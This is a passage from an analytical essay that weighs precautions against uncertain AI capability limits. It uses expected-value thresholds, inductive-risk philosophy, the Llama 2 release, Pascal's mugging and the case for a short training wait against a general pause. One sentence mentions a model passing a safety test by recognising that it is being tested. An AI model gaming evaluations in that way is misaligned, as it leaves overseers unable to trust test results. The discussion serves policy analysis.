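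Over five years the claim looks much weaker. By Todd's count, things that company leaders predicted took between one and three times as long as they said. In September 2026, OpenAI restated a target that was then eighteen months away. If reaching it takes one to three times that long, it will happen between March 2028 and March 2031. That whole range falls outside the next year but within the next five. A company's target is not a neutral forecast, and research could run into an unforeseen obstacle. But a critic who expects the limit to last until the end of 2031 needs to explain why, and a list of what models got wrong in 2026 doesn't do that.

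If the limit has the same chance *p* of holding each year, its chance of holding for five years is p⁵. The table uses the formula to calculate the resulting risk, with the original figures of 0.1% if the limit holds and 5% if it fails.

| Chance that the limit survives each year | Risk over one year | Chance that it survives five years | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.35% | 77% | 1.2% |
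| 75% | 1.3% | 24% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 3% | 4.8% |

The middle row seems closest to the evidence, though nobody has measured these chances. If it is right, AI probably won't do research unaided next year but probably will within five years. Two people who seem to disagree about AI may only be thinking of different periods.

The table keeps the 0.1% and the 5% fixed, but both should be lower for a single year, because an ability that arrives in November leaves little time for a catastrophe before the year ends. It also assumes that the limit has the same chance of surviving each year, which is unlikely. That chance will fall if models are closing the last gaps, and it should rise if the limit withstands several years of well-funded effort, since that would suggest the obstacle is harder to overcome than it looked. Epoch plans to expand its test and repeat it. If, at the end of 2027, new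 models still score near 15% on problems they haven't seen, that would be a good reason to move up a row in the table.

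## The cost of wrongly trusting a limit and of wrongly doubting it

If AI has a one-in-four chance of learning to do AI research unaided within a year, it probably won't. Whether people should prepare anyway depends on how much harm would come from preparing unnecessarily and how much from being unprepared.

People who trust a limit that later fails can be unprepared for what the new ability makes possible. If they instead doubt a limit that holds, they can waste money, hold back useful products and pass needlessly restrictive laws. The two mistakes harm different people. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a similar split in the regulation of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Industry pays for needless rules if studies overstate the harm from dioxins, while the public's health suffers if studies understate it. Needless precautions against AI would hurt developers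 and investors, but also patients waiting for a drug that AI might have found sooner. Misplaced trust in a limit could hurt anyone, including people who never used AI and had no say in how companies built it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the limit fails, *D* the expected loss if it fails and nobody has prepared, *f* the share of that loss which a precaution would avert, and *C* the cost of the precaution, which people pay whether or not the limit fails. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pD. With it, the total is C + p(1 − f)D. The precaution pays when the second figure is smaller, which happens when

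p > C / (f × D).

With C = 1, D = 100 and f = 0.2, the precaution prevents a loss of 20 if the limit fails, so it is worth taking once *p* exceeds 1/20, or 5%. Someone who is 90% sure of the limit should therefore take the precaution, but someone who is 97% sure should not.

*D* is the average harm across everything that might follow when a limit fails. If a failed limit leads one time in 20 to a catastrophe with a harm of 2,000, and otherwise to no harm, *D* is 100. A critic who thinks that even very capable AI would be harmless can put *D* close to zero, which makes almost no precaution worthwhile.

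| Case | C | f | D | Precaution pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 5% |
| The precaution works a tenth as well | 1 | 0.02 | 100 | 50% |
| The precaution costs ten times as much | 10 | 0.2 | 100 | 50% |
| It costs ten times as much and works a quarter as well | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 200%, so never |
| The loss is ten times as large | 1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

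Weather forecasters use the same rule for precautions that work perfectly, where the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A council with the second ratio should send out the lorries even when the chance of ice is only 13%, although most of those trips will be unnecessary.

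Richardson notes that the rule assumes people care only about their average expense over many occasions. That suits a council, which grits roads every winter. A catastrophe from AI might happen only once, leaving no later occasions over which to average the loss, so people who particularly want to avoid ruin would act at a lower *p*. The council also has years of records from which to estimate the chance of ice, and nobody has comparable records for estimating *p* or *D* for an AI catastrophe.

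### How sure is sure enough

The rule has a philosophical basis in what is now called inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in those terms.

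Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that one hypothesis can have many uses. We might be sure enough that a vaccine contains no live polio virus to give it to pet monkeys, but not to children. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting them. Similarly, the claim that language models cannot plan might have been certain enough in 2023 for a firm choosing scheduling software, but not for a government deciding whether anyone needed to monitor what the models' developers did next.

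Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 90%. Douglas gives a more practical answer that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In a 1978 study, toxicologists fed dioxin to rats and looked for liver tumours. Experts later examined the same slides twice more, and the tumour counts changed each time. In the last review, seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. The more borderline growths a pathologist calls cancerous, the more dangerous dioxin looks.

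Tests of AI have borderline cases too. If an agent completes three quarters of a simulated break-in, somebody has to decide whether it failed, and whether to try again with a better prompt. A tester who mostly fears false alarms may decide differently from one who mostly fears missing a danger, and a reader who sees only the word "failed" cannot tell which kind of tester decided. Steele concludes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments can't avoid such judgments.

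But the harm an error could cause is not evidence of what AI can do. Douglas agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel that values have no direct place in an argument about what is true. They affect how much evidence people should demand before relying on a claim. Someone who raises *p* because the consequences would be terrible, and then multiplies it by *D*, has counted the consequences twice.

### Waiting for the limit to fail

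The 5% threshold comes from comparing acting now with never acting. Ng and LeCun had a third option in mind, which was to act later, when people understood the problem better.

Whether to take a precaution now or wait for the limit to fail depends heavily on how much a late start would reduce the benefit. If the precaution would work just as well late, then with the figures from the first example, acting now costs 1 + 80*p* and waiting costs 81*p*, because people pay for the precaution only if they turn out to need it. Waiting is then cheaper whenever *p* is below 1. But if a late start averts only 5% of the loss instead of 20%, waiting costs 96*p*, and acting now is better whenever *p* exceeds about 6%.

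Stuart Russell argues for an early start in *Human Compatible* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he says, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison. Since people are already investing heavily in more capable AI, Russell compares the situation to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

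The asteroid example makes the decision look easier than it is, because astronomers would know that the asteroid was coming and when. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) relays a similar example from Russell, about aliens due to land in thirty years. He adds that even when the arrival date is unknown, people who propose to wait should have a schedule of what needs doing and how far ahead of the arrival each piece of work must start. Etzioni named his canaries and promised "ample time", but gave no such schedule.

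Yudkowsky mainly argues that no sign will ever settle the matter. He describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students in company were more afraid of looking foolish than of being wrong about the fire. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Signs of progress in AI are like the smoke, because people can always explain them away.

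*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of what could serve as an alarm, if enough people agreed on it beforehand. There was no such agreement when models reached that level in July 2025, and within weeks a White House adviser dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

Yudkowsky also argues that even the people closest to an invention can misjudge its date. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Like Rutherford's remark about moonshine, this is an example chosen because the forecast failed. A commenter on the essay offered a better argument. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. A correct estimate never falls, so it gives no warning, but the chance of a 1 within the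 next five rolls is always 23%. If preparation takes five rolls, it makes no sense to wait for the estimate to shrink before starting.

AI is more predictable than a die, because time horizons and test scores show some gaps closing. Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised. Even a fairly arbitrary sign might work if people agreed beforehand how to respond to it, as some AI companies have done with their thresholds.

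Governments may find this harder. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a legislature had started drafting a law at the beginning of that period and taken four years to pass it, the law would have been written for outdated models.

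### "Quite stupid": the release of Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a large language model that anyone could download and use for free. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the decision on BBC radio. According to *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually 'quite stupid'* (Taylor, 2023), he said the warnings of existential threats concerned models that could think for themselves and reproduce, which did not yet exist. He said Meta's models fell far short of that and were "in many ways" quite stupid, and he described them as gigantic auto-fill tools that guess the next word.

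Clegg was right that Llama 2 could not take over the world. But the critics Taylor mentions were worried about bad actors, who can misuse a model even if it cannot think for itself. Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a British government review of AI, went much further and compared the release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called this "complete hyperbole", which was fair for a model as weak as Llama 2.

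The harder problem is that nobody can undo such a release. Once people have downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), they can keep copies for ever, remove the safeguards, train the model further and connect it to tools that did not exist when Meta tested it. "Quite stupid" described the model as it was in July 2023, but to show that the release was safe, Meta needed a claim about everything people might later do with it.

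If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody finds a seriously harmful use for a model, the chance over ten years is about 18%. A company that controls the model can respond when the first case is discovered, but the developer of a downloaded model can't stop people from using it. In practice the added risk shrinks as better models become freely available, because a criminal in 2026 has little reason to use Llama 2.

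Clegg had better arguments for releasing Llama 2 than that the model was stupid. The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023) reports that he said 350 people had spent several months stress-testing Meta's models, and that firms were releasing models openly all the time. If a criminal could easily download a similar model elsewhere, withholding Llama 2 would have prevented almost no harm, so *f* was close to zero. According to Fortune (2023), supporters also expected the release to make AI more transparent and stop a few companies from acting as gatekeepers.

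The release was probably the right decision on those grounds, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to it. But those grounds applied only to that model at that time. The first company to release a much more capable model can't say that criminals could get the same thing elsewhere, and it may no longer be able to say that the model is stupid.

### What precautions can cost

Counting only what developers spend would make *C* too small, because a precaution can also delay AI's benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists medicine, science and the reduction of poverty among the benefits he expects. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year. If a precaution delayed it by two months, about 170,000 people would die who could have been saved. Those deaths should be counted just as deaths from an accident are.

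Precautions can also concentrate power. If a government lets only three companies train advanced models, those companies and the officials who license them gain an advantage over everyone else. In the worst case, a small group with sole control of very capable AI could make itself impossible to remove, which would also be an existential catastrophe. If a precaution cut the loss of 100 by 20 because it kept machines under control, but added 15 because it made it easier for a few people to take control, the net reduction would be only 5. The threshold in the first example would then rise from 5% to 20%.

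False alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply a rule used by forecasters to the fable. Running up the hill costs the villagers about $60 in lost work, and a wolf would eat about $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should call them whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his calls could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

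Roulston and Smith then assume that people become less willing to respond to warnings as false alarms become more common. When protection costs 1% of the possible loss, a forecaster should warn at a probability of 1% if the public always obeys. If the public is slightly less obedient and high probabilities are fairly common, the best threshold is about 30%, and waiting for that level cuts the average cost by more than half. When high probabilities are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because hardly anyone responds in either case.

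AI has already had early false alarms. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of any. People who remember that may discount the next warning, even if it concerns a far more capable model. This loss of trust is a stronger objection to public warnings, which work only if people believe them, than to a company tightening its security or testing a model for longer.

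Some precautions don't work. A rule that developers can evade by moving abroad, or a safety test that a model passes by recognising that it is being tested, has an *f* near zero however large the danger. Such a precaution may even do harm if it persuades people that somebody has dealt with the problem.

### Stakes large enough to justify anything

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky that Bostrom later developed, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic. You are almost certain he is lying, but he can always promise a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money.

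The same trick works on the decision rule, because the threshold falls towards zero as *D* grows. With C = 1 and f = 0.2, a loss of a trillion justifies the precaution even if the limit has only a one in 200 billion chance of failing. Jeffrey noticed the pattern in 1956. If knowledge is worth about a thousand times the effort of seeking it, it is rational to seek it at odds of one in a thousand. He added that the beliefs people defend in this way are typically "extremely vague", which is also true of "AI might do something terrible".

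Giving up on probabilities does not help. Jeffrey discusses one alternative, the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the first example, the worst outcome is a loss of 100 without the precaution and 81 with it, so the rule favours the precaution however unlikely the danger is. Jeffrey calls the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism.

A better defence is to leave astronomical numbers out of *D*. Suppose that if a limit failed, there would be a 1% chance of AI killing everyone now alive. The expected loss would be 80 million deaths, not counting future generations. If there is a 10% chance that the limit fails, a precaution that averts a fifth of the loss saves 1.6 million lives on average. The overall chance of catastrophe in this example is one in a thousand, much higher than the probabilities a mugger relies on, though somebody still has to justify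 the 1% estimate.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that people who worry about existential risk have justified such figures. On his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, he argues that they have moved their attention from dangers scientists can examine closely, such as asteroids, to dangers much harder to check, such as AI. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he also questions whether AI could improve itself explosively, since good ideas get harder to find and one bottleneck can hold up everything else. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence against him, though it falls far short of explosive improvement.

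His most surprising argument, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), is that a high level of risk can make it less valuable to reduce risk. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of surviving this century, including all the centuries that might follow, is v/r. A precaution that removes a share *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore

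f × r × (v/r) = f × v.

Removing a fifth of this century's risk is worth a fifth of one century, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but this is offset by there being less future to save, because a humanity that survives this century will probably perish soon afterwards.

People who claim astronomical stakes must therefore also assume that the danger is high now and will later fall to almost nothing. Some hope that well-controlled AI would bring this about, but Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall weak. Precautions can still be worthwhile under his result, because a fifth of a century of everybody's lives is an enormous amount. That could easily justify a cheap precaution, but an expensive one would need a much better case than "the whole future is at stake".

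### A short wait or a general pause

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Under the terms quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a government agency could lengthen it, and companies could still use the model for other things. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment.

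Amodei opposes a general pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. He thinks learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

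Using the project's model, Lifland roughly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The 14-day version would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

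According to Lotz, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Better security may still be worth six weeks, but as a way of slowing AI down, the delay sets Anthropic back a lot for little effect.

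The next table applies the decision rule to a short wait and a general pause. *D* is 100 throughout, and the other figures are invented to show how the comparison works. The last two columns give the expected benefit minus the cost.

| Precaution | C | f | Pays if *p* exceeds | Net benefit at *p* = 10% | Net benefit at *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25% | −0.3 | +0.5 |
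| Pause that other countries join | 10 | 0.4 | 25% | −6 | +10 |
| Pause that other countries ignore | 10 | 0.05 | 200%, so never | −9.5 | −7.5 |

On these figures, the short wait and the pause that others join have the same threshold, although the pause costs twenty times as much. A wrong decision about the pause therefore does much more harm. Only waiting is far too little if the limit is likely to fail, and pausing is a large and needless loss if it is likely to hold. Whether other countries join affects the case for a pause more than any plausible change in *p*. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about a pause, because Amodei expects China to carry on and Lifland thinks it might negotiate.

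The short wait is also easier to correct. An agency can lengthen it if the evidence gets worse or drop it if it achieves nothing. Lifland values even the 14-day version as practice.

A three-month ban on using new models for AI research should also appeal to anyone who doubts that AI can help much with that research. If the doubt is correct, researchers lose very little under the ban. They lose more only as the models become more useful to them, which is when the critic's limit is starting to fail. By contrast, if the limit holds, a general pause gives up the benefits of better models and gets nothing in return.
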